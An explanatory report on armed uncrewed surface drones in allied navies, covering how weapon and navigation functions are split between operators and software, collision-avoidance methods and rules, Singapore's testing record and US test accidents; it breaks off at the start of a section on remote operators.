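# Autonomy and human control of weapons on allied navies' armed surface drones

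## Armed surface drones and the functions that can be automated

An armed surface drone is a boat that carries a weapon and has nobody aboard. Navies call all such crewless boats uncrewed surface vessels, or USVs, and many are unarmed and survey the seabed, hunt mines or listen for submarines. Most armed ones are small and fast, about 5 to 17 metres long. Some carry guns, rockets, missiles or torpedoes and return afterwards. Others are one-way attack boats, which carry an explosive charge in the hull and are destroyed when they hit the target.

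A gun on an armed surface drone usually sits on a remote weapon station, a mount with cameras that a gunner aims and fires from a console elsewhere. Motors hold the barrel steady as the hull rolls and pitches. Crewed warships have these mounts too, with the gunner sitting below decks. Moving the console off the ship requires a good radio or satellite link, but the gunner can still decide whether to shoot, so a boat without a crew does not necessarily fire by itself.

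Operators at a console on another ship or on shore, or software aboard the boat, must now make every decision that a crew would have made on the spot. The main question about these boats is how states divide those decisions between people and software.

The states covered here are allies or partners of the United States. Britain and Turkey belong to NATO. Washington lists Israel as a major non-NATO ally, while Singapore and Ukraine are partners that have no mutual-defence treaty with the United States. The United States is the natural comparison, and its forces have looked at several of the same boats. In 2006, the Israeli firm Rafael, together with BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin, showed its Protector boat to the US Navy and Coast Guard. The British firm Kraken has worked with US Special Operations Command, according to Army Recognition's *UK Royal Navy Deploys 20 Kraken K3 Drone Boats for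 Littoral Warfare*.

### The boats

Israel's Protector, a 9-metre boat with an inflatable collar, was the first armed surface drone in operational service. Singapore sent it to the Persian Gulf in 2005 aboard a landing ship. Singapore's navy has since moved on to a much larger boat, the 30-tonne MARSEC. From 2023 MARSEC sailed with two people aboard, and since January 2025 it has patrolled the waters around Singapore with no one aboard and two operators ashore, according to Naval News' *Singapore USVs begin uncrewed patrols in busy waterways*. Israel's other boat, the Seagull, is mainly for hunting submarines but can also carry a gun. Markose reported in *NAVDEX 2025* that its maker, Elbit Systems, expected to deliver the first of a larger fourth generation by early 2027 to a customer it would not name.

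Turkey has the widest range of types. ULAQ, an 11-metre missile boat, hit a target with a guided Cirit missile in May 2021. The newest boat in what is now the ULAQ family is the ULAQ-6 KAMA, a one-way attack boat that the Turkish daily Yeni Akit covered in *Kamikaze İDA ULAQ-6 KAMA denizlerde fırtına gibi esiyor* (2026). The observers' day of the navy's autumn exercise for uncrewed systems, held off Antalya in October, involved 18 ships, 11 aircraft and 1,300 personnel, and a small piloted drone destroyed an explosive boat, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli İnsansız Deniz Sistemleri Tatbikatı-2026'nın "Seçkin Gözlemci Günü" tamamlandı* (2026). Aselsan's Albatros-S is also an explosive boat, and its maker intends it to attack in groups of up to eight. In May 2026 Turkey was planning to buy 100 one-way boats for swarm attacks, according to Yaylali's *Turkey to buy 100 one-way explosive naval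 drones for swarm attacks* (2026). Several Turkish firms build such boats, so the plan does not show that the Albatros-S has entered service in numbers.

Britain's Kraken K3 Scout belongs on the list with a caveat. A Kraken official described its original design as a "low-cost, one-way-attack solution", according to Shephard Media's *Kraken Technology group debuts K3 Scout USV in North America*, and its payload bay can take weapons. The Royal Navy bought 20 for £12.3 million, as set out in the Royal Navy's *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations* (2026). But Army Recognition found that the navy had not publicly confirmed any gun or missile for them. In November 2026 MercoPress' *RN inaugurates “hybrid navy” with its First Autonomous Squadron of un-crewed boats* (2026) still treated strike as one possible use of the bay, next to radar and jamming. (Even the size of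 the payload is uncertain: MercoPress gives 400 kg, Army Recognition and Shephard Media 600.)

The K3's service record is also very short. In June 2026 the defence company QinetiQ was helping to prepare the boats for the Strait of Hormuz (Dee, *Royal Navy and QinetiQ preparing Kraken K3 Scout USV for deployment*). On 5 November the navy commissioned the 1st Autonomous Squadron, a unit of about 180 people, to run them (Allison, *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron*, 2026). The BBC then expected the first operational deployment "in the coming months", according to Fox and Lion's *Royal Navy Commissions First Autonomous Boat Squadron* (2026). Forces News reported the first launch and recovery from a warship, HMS Stirling Castle, only on 3 December, in *Royal Navy puts Kraken drone boat through first warship launch and recovery*.

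The other British entry is a company demonstrator and belongs to no navy. BAE Systems installed its Nautomate control system on a 14-metre patrol craft from an Omani builder and fired the boat's gun in a trial (Bahtic, 2026, *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*).

Ukraine's boats are the ones with a combat record. They have repeatedly struck Russian warships in the Black Sea, and on 2 May 2025 a Magura shot down a Russian Su-30 fighter, as Shephard Media noted. Military intelligence runs the Magura and the Security Service of Ukraine runs the Sea Baby, so neither of the two main types is strictly a navy boat.

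| Boat | Maker | User | Length | Weapons | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Rafael, Israel | Israel, Singapore | 9 m; later version 11 m | Machine gun on a remote station | Singapore deployed it from 2005 and now patrols with MARSEC |
| Seagull | Elbit Systems, Israel | Undisclosed (fourth generation) | 12 m; fourth generation longer | 12.7 mm gun, torpedoes; fourth generation up to 30 mm gun or rockets | First fourth-generation delivery due by early 2027 |
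| ULAQ | Ares Shipyard and Meteksan, Turkey | Turkey, Qatar | 11 m | Guided missiles or 12.7 mm gun | In Turkish service; Qatar ordered it in 2024 |
| Albatros-S | Aselsan, Turkey | Turkey | 7.2 m | Explosive charge | Destroyed a target in a test in October 2023 |
| K3 Scout | Kraken, Britain | Britain | 8.4 m | None confirmed; modular bay | 20 bought; squadron commissioned in November 2026 |
| P38 test boat | Der'a hull, BAE Systems controls | None | 14 m | Gun on a Seahawk remote station | Company trial with live fire, reported in November 2026 |
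| MARSEC | Singapore state laboratories and ST Electronics | Singapore | 16.9 m | 12.7 mm gun on a Hitrole remote station | Uncrewed patrols since January 2025 |
| Magura | Ukrainian industry | Ukraine, military intelligence | About 5.5 m (V5 model) | Explosive charge; anti-aircraft missiles on some | In combat |
| Sea Baby | Ukrainian industry | Ukraine, Security Service | About 6 m | Explosive charge; rockets or machine gun on some | In combat |

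### Why "autonomous" is a poor description

People use "autonomous" even for vessels that are remotely controlled. MercoPress, for example, called the new British unit "The First Autonomous squadron, which is remotely controlled". Elbit Systems' product page for its Seagull boat, *Seagull USV*, calls the boat "fully autonomous" but also describes a control station that runs two boats at once and a gun that is "remote controlled". Both descriptions can be true because they concern different jobs.

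An armed boat has at least seven jobs to do:

1. Steering, which means holding a course and speed or following a route.
2. Avoiding traffic.
3. Finding a target, that is, picking one contact out of everything on the radar and cameras.
4. Identifying it: working out what the contact is and whether it is hostile.
5. Authorising fire, the decision that this particular target may be attacked.
6. Aiming, with allowance for range and for the movement of both boats.
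7. Firing.

A person or a machine can do each of the seven functions, which gives 128 possible combinations. Most would make no sense, but many are practical. The word "autonomous" does not specify which combination a boat uses. In sales material it generally refers to the first two functions, while a reader worried about killer robots takes it to mean the fourth and fifth.

The boundaries between these functions also cause problems, especially the one between finding and identifying. BAE Systems' *Nautomate*, the brochure for its control system, describes machine vision that sorts traffic and navigation marks into 14 categories, so that the software can tell a sailing boat from a passenger ship or a naval vessel from a motor boat. This helps to avoid collisions, but it doesn't establish whether a motor boat is a threat, since a smuggler, an angler and an attacker can all use the same hull.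 Yet "identify" is used both for classifying a vessel and for judging it to be a threat. In one part of the P38 trial, by Bahtic's account, the boat "autonomously identified a simulated threat vessel" and chased it, though it may only have matched a contact to a description that the testers had supplied. In the other part, which used live ammunition, a human operator identified the target as a threat.

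Authorising and firing are easy to confuse because a gunner who works the mount by hand does both within a second or so. They become separate steps when software fires the gun after a person has approved the target, and then it matters a great deal which of the two a manufacturer means by "human control".

Most of the legal and moral argument about these seven jobs concerns identification and authorisation, and few people object to a motor that keeps a gun barrel level. But the early jobs affect the later ones. If software sorts the contacts, it also determines which ones the operator sees, and the operator cannot identify a boat that isn't shown or decide to spare it.

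### Levels of autonomy

Manufacturers and navies often use a single number instead. The scales differ in detail but run the same way, from direct human control to none. BAE Systems' version is typical:

- Level 0 is a boat with people aboard and no automation.
- Level 1 is remote control. An operator steers throughout, with simple aids such as holding a heading or a speed.
- At level 2 the boat follows waypoints and does basic collision avoidance, and a person has to keep watching. BAE's phrase is "hands off, eyes on".
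- At level 3 software runs a mission from beginning to end and people step in only for the more complex or critical decisions.
- Level 4 is full autonomy, meaning complex missions with no need for human oversight.

The same autonomy level can mean different things on different scales. Before the K3s, the Royal Navy bought seven experimental boats called Rattler, which Molinelli (2026), in *Kraken to supply 20 USV K3 to the Royal Navy*, describes as having "Autonomy Level 3, denoting Remote Control". On BAE's scale, remote control is level 1, and a level 3 boat runs whole missions. The Rattler figure probably comes from the degrees that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has used for merchant ships, where the third degree is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers aboard.

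A boat's level of autonomy can change during a voyage. Nautomate's standard modes include remote piloting, pre-set routes and simple behaviours such as holding station, so one boat might leave harbour at level 1 and cross open water at level 2 an hour later.

A bigger problem for weapons is that the scale mostly covers the voyage. BAE lists "remotely operated weapon systems" separately, among the payloads a customer can add, along with surveillance cameras and loudhailers. A level 3 boat could therefore carry a gun that a person aims by hand. Firing is presumably one of the "critical decisions" that level 3 leaves to people, but the company does not say so, and level 4 no longer reserves those decisions for people.

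### In the loop and on the loop

A weapon with a "human in the loop" cannot attack until a person approves, while one with a "human on the loop" can attack by itself as a person watches and can stop it.

If the operator does nothing, a drone with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead with the attack. In the second case, human control depends on the control link and the time available to intervene. An operator who can no longer see what is happening, or who has only two seconds to object, has no real control over the attack.

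Being in the loop also has a weak point, because a single approval can cover more than one target. In the P38 trial, the approval covered only one designated target. If an officer instead approved fire at any boat crossing a certain line in the next hour, a person would still have approved before the attack, and a manufacturer might still say "in the loop". But software would be choosing the targets, which is very close to what most people mean by an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

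The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe control of a single function better than control of a whole boat. An operator can be on the loop for steering, watching the boat follow its route and ready to take over, while in the loop for the gun.

### A boat that patrols by itself while a person fires its gun

MARSEC is close to this arrangement. On a hypothetical patrol in the Singapore Strait, software keeps the drone on its route and steers it around a tanker, using a collision-avoidance system that Singapore tested at length before taking the crews off. The radar then shows a small craft loitering near an anchorage. One of the two operators ashore turns the camera on it, tries the loudhailer and the searchlight, and gets no reply. The craft turns towards a ship and speeds up. The operators judge it to be hostile and get permission to fire, and one of them aims the weapon and presses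 the trigger. The equipment is real, and a remote weapon station in its ordinary mode works this way, but the shooting is invented. Naval News reports patrols, escorts and investigations but no shots.

The P38 in its live-fire run makes a useful comparison:

| Function | Patrol boat with a hand-fired gun | P38 in BAE's live-fire run |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Software, with operators watching | Software |
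| Avoiding traffic | Software | Software |
| Finding a target | Sensors plot contacts; a person picks one out | Not reported for this run; software in the separate patrol run |
| Identifying it | Person | Person |
| Authorising fire | Person | Person |
| Aiming | Person, on a stabilised mount | Software |
| Firing | Person | Software, after approval |

The patrol boat would rate level 2 or 3 on BAE's scale, and a newspaper could reasonably call it autonomous, but its gun is no more autonomous than one on a crewed warship with the gunner below decks. On the P38, software also does the aiming and firing, but a human is still in the loop because nothing fires until a person has specified the target and approved the attack.

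The P38's software already aims and fires its gun. If software also found, identified and authorised the target, the P38 would be an autonomous weapon system. For the patrol boat to become one, software would have to take over the aiming and firing as well. Neither boat would need a new hull, and an observer on another ship would probably not notice the change.

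## Steering and collision avoidance

Navies have handed steering and collision avoidance over to software more fully than any other job. Holding a course is the easier task, and ships have had autopilots for about a century. Avoiding traffic is harder because other vessels move, some of them break the rules, and the drone has nobody aboard to keep a lookout. An armed drone can kill people by running into a ferry or a fishing boat, so the quality of this software matters even where a person has full control of the gun.

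### From sensors to a manoeuvre

Collision-avoidance software repeats the same steps, often several times a second. It gathers sensor data and builds a track of each nearby vessel (its position, course and speed). It then checks each track for a risk of collision. If it finds one, it chooses a manoeuvre, then steers back to the planned route when the danger has passed.

Every sensor has limitations. Radar measures distance and direction in the dark and through most weather, but a small wooden or plastic boat gives a weak echo that waves can hide. Cameras can distinguish a tug from a yacht, but fog and glare obscure their view, and a single camera measures direction much better than distance. Larger ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). These data are precise, but a ship's crew can switch off the transponder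 or send false data, and many small boats don't have one. Charts and satellite positioning cover fixed features such as shoals and traffic lanes.

Singapore's MARSEC boat has radar and 360-degree cameras on top, according to *Navy’s unmanned vessels patrolling S’pore waters* (Tham, 2025). It also uses charts, AIS and satellite positioning (MINDEF, *The Republic of Singapore Navy’s Unmanned Surface Vessels Progressively Operationalised*, 2025).

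The software then has to work out which readings come from the same object. A radar echo, a shape on camera and an AIS message may all come from one tanker, or the echo may come from a fishing boat just in front of it. If the software treats the two vessels as one, the fishing boat disappears from its record of nearby traffic.

Radar tracking calculates a vessel's speed from a series of positions, so speed is especially sensitive to small errors in them. If two radar readings three seconds apart are each 20 metres out, in opposite directions, the calculated speed could be wrong by 26 knots. Tracking software therefore averages over many readings, which makes it slower to detect that a vessel has turned.

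When the software detects a collision risk, it looks for a change of course or speed that leaves enough distance without sending the boat into a third vessel or onto a shoal. It must also time the return to the route carefully, because a boat that turns back too soon may head straight for the vessel it has just avoided.

### The closest point of approach

The usual test for collision risk is the closest point of approach, the smallest distance there will be between two vessels if neither changes course or speed. The software needs both that distance and the time until the vessels reach it.

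Put the drone at the centre of a map. The other vessel is x nautical miles to the east and y to the north. Subtract the drone's velocity from the other vessel's to get the relative velocity, u knots eastward and w knots northward. After t hours the square of the distance between them is (x + ut)² + (y + wt)². Setting the derivative of that expression to zero gives the time at which the distance is smallest:

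t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

The distance at that moment is:

d = √[(x + ut)² + (y + wt)²]

A negative t means that the vessels have already passed their closest point and are moving apart.

Say the drone is heading north at 20 knots. Another vessel is 2 nautical miles east and 2 north of it, heading west at 15 knots. So x = 2 and y = 2. The other vessel's velocity is 15 knots westward and the drone's is 20 knots northward, which gives u = −15 and w = −20. Then:

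t = (30 + 40) / (225 + 400) = 70 / 625 = 0.112 hours, or 6.7 minutes

d = √[(2 − 1.68)² + (2 − 2.24)²] = √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.4 nautical miles

The vessels will pass about 740 metres apart. The programmers have to choose the limit that determines whether that is too close. A master in the open ocean would usually want more room, but ships in a crowded strait routinely pass at such distances.

The answer also depends heavily on how accurately the other vessel is tracked. If it is moving at 20 knots rather than the estimated 15, the two vessels collide after six minutes. A sensible program therefore considers a range of possible speeds and courses for each vessel, and treats the encounter as risky if many of them bring the vessels too close together.

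Sailors test for collision risk by eye, with a compass. Under Rule 7 of the collision regulations, as printed in *COLREG* (2026), a risk exists if the bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably change". In one example, the bearing moves only from 45 to 48 degrees in the first two minutes, while the distance drops from 2.8 miles to 2. Two minutes later the bearing is 56 degrees. Because the bearing changes slowly at first and quickly near the end, a watchkeeper or a program has the weakest evidence early on, when a manoeuvre would be easiest.

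### The rules of the road

The closest point of approach shows whether two vessels need to do something. It doesn't settle which of them should move. For that, navigators use the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. They apply to "all vessels upon the high seas" and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can use. (Whether a navy's drone is also a warship is a separate legal question.)

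Even before an encounter, Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". People disagree about whether a boat with nobody aboard can do this. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, recalled a study in which a US Coast Guard officer argued that uncrewed vessels fail to comply. One reply is that cameras, microphones and radar can feed information to a person ashore or a program, and that a camera can cover all directions continuously. The disagreement is over whether "sight and hearing" means human senses or the information a vessel must have. If it means the information, a drone can comply, but only if a person or program uses that information.

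Rule 6 requires a vessel to keep to a safe speed, at which it can avoid a collision and stop in a suitable distance. That speed depends on factors including visibility, traffic, stopping distance and the chance that radar will miss a small boat. For a drone, it also depends on the range of its sensors. If its cameras can pick out a kayak at 300 metres, a drone doing 25 knots has about 23 seconds to avoid it.

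The rules for two power-driven vessels that can see each other cover three kinds of encounter, which *COLREG Rules*, an unofficial summary, sets out briefly:

- **Head-on:** both vessels turn to starboard, that is, to the right, and pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing:** the vessel that has the other on its starboard side keeps out of the way.
- **Overtaking:** the vessel coming up from behind keeps clear of the one it is passing.

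When two vessels cross or one overtakes the other, the give-way vessel must take early and substantial action to keep clear. The other, called the stand-on vessel, should hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be.

In the worked example the other vessel is on the drone's starboard side, so the drone must give way. If it carried on north it would cross half a mile ahead of the other vessel's bow, which the crossing rule tells it to avoid where circumstances allow. The drone has several ways of giving way, and they differ a good deal. Leaving out the few seconds that a turn takes, the same formulas give these results:

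| Drone's action at the start | Closest distance, nautical miles | Time, minutes | Drone passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds north at 20 knots | 0.4 | 6.7 | Ahead |
| Turns 15 degrees to starboard | 0.06 | 6.1 | Barely astern |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard | 0.5 | 5.5 | Astern |
| Turns 60 degrees to starboard | 1.3 | 4.4 | Astern |
| Slows to 10 knots, still heading north | 0.6 | 9.2 | Astern |

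A 15-degree turn is much worse than doing nothing, because it brings the vessels within about 110 metres of each other, less than the length of many ships. This is a good practical reason to require a give-way vessel to take substantial action. A large turn also shows up clearly on the other vessel's radar, so its crew can see what the drone is doing.

Human crews get crossings wrong as well. In June 2017 the US destroyer Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, killing seven of the destroyer's sailors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the destroyer had a duty to give way in the crossing and that its bridge team failed to take early and substantial action, according to gCaptain's *NTSB issues safety recommendations in USS Fitzgerald collision investigation*. The drone in the example has the same duty. A program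 that reliably made the 60-degree turn would have done better than that crew, so a few software failures don't by themselves show that a crewed boat would be safer.

### Why good seamanship is hard to program

The COLREGs rule that a vessel with another on its starboard side keeps clear is easy to code. Much of the rest of the COLREGs relies on words such as "early", "substantial", "safe" and "proper", which nobody has defined numerically. No single set of values would work everywhere, because margins suited to the Singapore Strait would be reckless in mid-ocean, and mid-ocean margins would leave a boat in the Strait unable to move.

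Rule 2 is harder still. It holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required "by the ordinary practice of seamen", usually called good seamanship. Special circumstances may also make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and a programmer can't list those circumstances in advance. An experienced skipper knows that the ferry at a certain pier always swings wide when it leaves, or that a yacht with a child at the tiller may move unpredictably, and gives both more room than the rules require.

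A stand-on vessel should hold its course at first, may act once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way, and must act when the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. The timing is difficult for software because a drone that turns too early may steer into the path of a give-way vessel that was about to respond, while one that waits too long may collide with it.

Avoiding collisions is harder with several vessels nearby, because the main encounter rules deal with two at a time. A drone may be required to hold its course for a tug on its port side and, at the same time, to turn for a coaster on its starboard side. In busy straits, a vessel under 20 metres must also not impede a power-driven ship following a traffic lane. This rule applies to MARSEC and most other armed surface drones.

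The crossing rule applies only to vessels in sight of one another, which Rule 3 limits to cases where "one can be observed visually from the other". In fog or other restricted visibility, neither vessel has the right to stand on, and both must be ready to manoeuvre. A drone therefore needs a way to tell which rules apply. It isn't obvious whether detecting a hull through mist with a thermal camera counts as observing it visually.

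*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of vision and sensor systems, describes interpreting the COLREGs and encoding them in algorithms as a continuing challenge. It identifies two broad ways of choosing a manoeuvre. One uses model-based methods, which calculate the manoeuvre from the vessels' motion and the limits on that motion. A version of this rules out every combination of course and speed that would bring the boat too close to another vessel, and chooses from the rest. A minimum distance of half a mile would rule out the first two actions in the table above and only just allow the 30-degree turn.

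Reinforcement learning instead trains a program in a simulator, where it earns rewards for safe progress and loses them for collisions or breaches of the rules. The program may find good manoeuvres that no engineer wrote down, but engineers then have trouble explaining or predicting what it will do in situations it has not practised. Simulated water also differs from real water, and *Sim2Sea* (2026) deals with transferring a learned policy from simulation to real, congested waters. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) treats other ships and shallow water together, because a turn to starboard that is correct under the collision rules can still run a vessel aground.

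Some recent work uses real boats. Silva de Lima, in *Toward Safe Autonomy at Sea*, tested a COLREGs-compliant system in field trials. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, with no collisions and no rule violations. Its planner recalculated ten times a second, predicting both where the other vessel was going and how it would respond. In a head-on meeting, each vessel's planner planned half of the manoeuvre and predicted that the other vessel would make the rest. In one crossing, the stand-on vessel had not yet started moving, so the give-way vessel planned to go straight on, then veered to starboard two seconds later, once the stand-on vessel had picked up speed.

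This is encouraging but limited evidence. Both vessels were running the planner, so each was programmed to behave as the other's planner assumed. A fishing boat with nobody at the wheel would be a harder test. The sample is also small. Even if every encounter were equally risky, 20 encounters without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Singapore's tests

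Singapore has published more about its testing than any other operator of the boats covered here. More than 1,000 vessels pass through the Singapore Strait each day, so Singapore's navy could not assume its drones would have open water. Engineers from DSO National Laboratories and the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) developed the collision-avoidance software, called Collision Detection and Collision Avoidance. They first analysed years of traffic patterns in the Strait, according to Pioneer (2021), the magazine of Singapore's armed forces.

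The algorithm is rules-based, meaning that the boat follows instructions engineers wrote for different traffic situations, with the COLREGs as the standard. MINDEF gave predictability as the benefit, since the boat should respond much as a crewed vessel would. This helps officers on other ships in the Strait anticipate what it will do next. Written instructions also let testers trace a bad turn to a particular rule. The algorithm is weakest in situations the engineers didn't foresee.

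Singapore had no established international standard for how much testing was enough. Chng Zhen Hao, who runs DSTA's work on uncrewed naval systems, said in DSTA's *Making Waves in Maritime Security* (2025) that his team and the navy built their own framework, borrowing from other fields that use autonomous machines. They also had foreign defence and maritime experts review the method. According to Tham, Singapore consulted experts from countries including Britain, France, the United States and the Netherlands.

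In the first stage of testing, the algorithm covered more than 12 million simulated kilometres, using real-time traffic data, and had no collisions. MINDEF equated this with 26 years of real-world testing. A single boat would have to run day and night at about 28 knots to cover that distance in 26 years, so a boat that patrolled more slowly or spent time in harbour would need far longer.

The distance is impressive, and simulation is the only sensible place to try thousands of near misses, but it tests the algorithm only in the conditions the engineers have modeled. If the simulator gives the boat cleaner radar pictures than it gets in a rainstorm, the results will overstate how well the algorithm performs. Live traffic data are also limited, because a real tanker's crew can't react to a drone that exists only in a computer. The engineers would have to model the crew's reactions too.

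The second stage took place on the water, by day and night and in all weathers, with a safety crew aboard who could take over. MINDEF reported a total of more than 1,000 hours of autonomous operation with no need for human intervention. Uncrewed patrols began after these trials, in January 2025. A person still sets the mission and plots the course, and the boat then steers itself.

### What a thousand clean hours prove

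A record of zero interventions doesn't show that the rate is zero. Suppose the boat needs help at a constant average rate of r times an hour. The probability of getting through T hours without any intervention is then e^(−rT). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that probability to 5% and solve for r:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = 3.0

If the trials ran for 1,000 hours without an intervention, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 interventions per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a run that long without an intervention would happen less than one time in twenty.

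MARSEC can stay out for more than 36 hours. At the upper limit of the intervention rate, a boat would need help about once in every nine 36-hour patrols, or about 13 times a year if it spent half the year at sea. The true rate may well be far lower, but 1,000 hours are too few to establish that. Singapore would need about 30,000 hours without an intervention to bring the limit down to one in 10,000 hours.

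The calculation also treats all hours as equally difficult, but steering among fishing boats at night in heavy rain is much harder than steering on a calm morning, and the published total does not separate hours by conditions. If the engineers changed the software during that period, the earlier hours are weaker evidence of how the version now on patrol performs.

However, a cautious safety crew would take over many times before one collision, so a run with no interventions is stronger evidence of safety than an equally long run with no collisions. The figure dates from February 2025 and excludes later patrols. With four boats in service, Singapore should have a far longer record by now, and publishing it would answer much of the statistical objection.

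### Seagull and the British and Turkish boats

There is less evidence for the other boats. Israel's Seagull has an autonomous navigation system with obstacle avoidance that meets the collision regulations (COLREGs), according to the trade site Naval Technology. The claim is weak without test results, and the site's profile gives no hours, encounters or interventions. Much of the COLREGs depends on judgment, so a program may follow the crossing rule perfectly and still go too fast in fog. Seagull can also sail with people aboard, which would let a navy use a safety crew as Singapore did.

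BAE Systems relied on another company for navigation in its earlier British test boats. From 2017 it used a 9.5-metre inflatable, the P950, to test equipment for an autonomous version of the Pacific 24, a small boat that Royal Navy ships carry. Scott reported in *Pacific 24 USV to support NavyX programme* that ASV, a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris, provided COLREGs-compliant navigation software and another firm provided the remote weapon station. The navy then paid £3.2 million for a 12-month project to convert a Pacific 24 and connect it to a frigate's combat system.

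According to Scott, the P950 had carried out complex, multi-phase missions. This is evidence that the software could run a mission, but not of how well it handled heavy traffic. The result also does not automatically apply to the P38, the newer BAE boat that fired its gun under Nautomate control. A different hull stops and turns differently, so even the same avoidance software would need new limits and tests.

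Turkey's boats have the least public evidence on collision avoidance. Neither ULAQ nor Albatros-S has a published test record comparable to Singapore's. Albatros-S boats must also avoid one another when they operate as a group, and a group of eight contains 28 pairs that could collide. The boats can share their positions and plans by radio, which makes avoidance easier as long as the radio works and every boat reports correctly.

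Armed boats of all kinds sometimes have to get close to another vessel, which further complicates collision avoidance. MARSEC intercepts suspicious vessels, and a one-way attack boat has to hit its target. The software must then stop avoiding that vessel while still avoiding all others. If it confuses them, the boat could avoid a smuggler's vessel and head for a ferry.

### Accidents in American tests

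In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone struck the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, reporting for Reuters in August 2025, obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) concluded from the footage that the stalled boat was probably a Saronic Corsair and the other a BlackSea GARC, a 16-foot boat that the Navy was buying in large numbers.

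A stationary boat is one of the simplest obstacles to avoid, because there is no course to predict and no question of which vessel should give way. The published accounts don't establish whether the moving drone's avoidance software was not running, failed to detect the other boat, or detected it but didn't turn the drone, and each of these faults would need a different remedy.

A few weeks earlier, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support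 boat*. The Maritime Executive attributed the command to a human participant, which goes further than the Navy's statement.

Jeans's source, a person with direct knowledge of both accidents, attributed them to human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. This is also a concern for allied navies, because many of them buy the hull from one company and the control system from another. Even if each part passes its own tests, it may still process the other's messages incorrectly.

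After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended its product. Jeans did not establish that the company's software caused either accident, so the pause is weak evidence against the navigation software on the British test boats.

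In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats using software from the American company Anduril, but the boats rejected their inputs and stopped, becoming a possible hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them back through the night, finishing at nine in the morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a hostile blog post, relays this account from a Wall Street Journal report, in which the Navy maintained that it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is often a sensible response to a fault on land, but a boat that stops at sea drifts, and other vessels have to go round it.

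Later American tests had better results. Two Watcher boats from the shipbuilder HII, delivered in December 2025, completed a test programme for the Marine Corps. The Defense Innovation Unit said the Watcher made autonomous transits of hundreds of miles and sprinted to intercept an uncooperative, manoeuvring vessel, according to Naval Today's *HII’s Watcher USV completes US Marine Corps test program* (2026). Those tasks are demanding, but the public account does not include counts of traffic encounters or human interventions to compare with Singapore's.

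### A drone that other boats cannot see

Avoidance software steers only the drone, so the other vessel's skipper also has to notice the drone. On Lake Erie in August 2024, the skipper of a 45-foot motor yacht did not notice an unarmed 15.7-foot research drone that was holding its position, and ran over it. The drone, which belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), became tangled in one of the yacht's propeller pods. One person had a minor injury, and the drone, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

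The NTSB published its findings on the Lake Erie collision in October 2026. Schuler (2026) reported in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that only about a foot of the drone's hull showed above the water and that it could not sound a warning. The drone was running in a mode that returned it to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away, and it could not assess or avoid traffic. A pilot ashore was supposed to be watching, but the NTSB judged that passive monitoring was not enough in an area full of pleasure boats. There were also failings on the yacht. According to Swanson, its skipper never saw the drone, had folded down the radar mast and was not watching the chart display or listening to the radio.

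The Lake Erie accident is relevant to armed boats with low hulls, though it is not evidence against Singapore's algorithm, because the drone involved had much less automation than MARSEC. Designers try to make attack boats hard to see and hard to detect by radar, so fishermen have as much trouble spotting them as enemy lookouts do. The COLREGs work best when each vessel can see the other and respond. If only the drone can detect the other vessel, its software has to do all the avoiding, even when the other vessel should have given way.

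The NTSB asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for the visibility and collision avoidance of uncrewed vessels, and told NOAA to match its monitoring to what each vessel can actually do by itself. The Coast Guard had drafted guidance in 2020 and had been working on another policy document since 2021, but had published neither when the NTSB reported.

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and covers cargo ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. The organisation plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). A code for cargo ships would leave navies to decide how much testing an armed boat needs before it sails among other ships.

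## Remote operators and loss of the control link

A surface drone that avoids traffic by itself still has operators on another ship or on shore, who plan its route, watch its cameras and control its weapon. They rely on the control link, the radio or satellite connection that carries their commands to the boat and returns video and data. When the link fails, the boat has only the instructions stored aboard, so somebody has to decide before the voyage what the boat will do and what will happen to its weapon.

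### Who sits where

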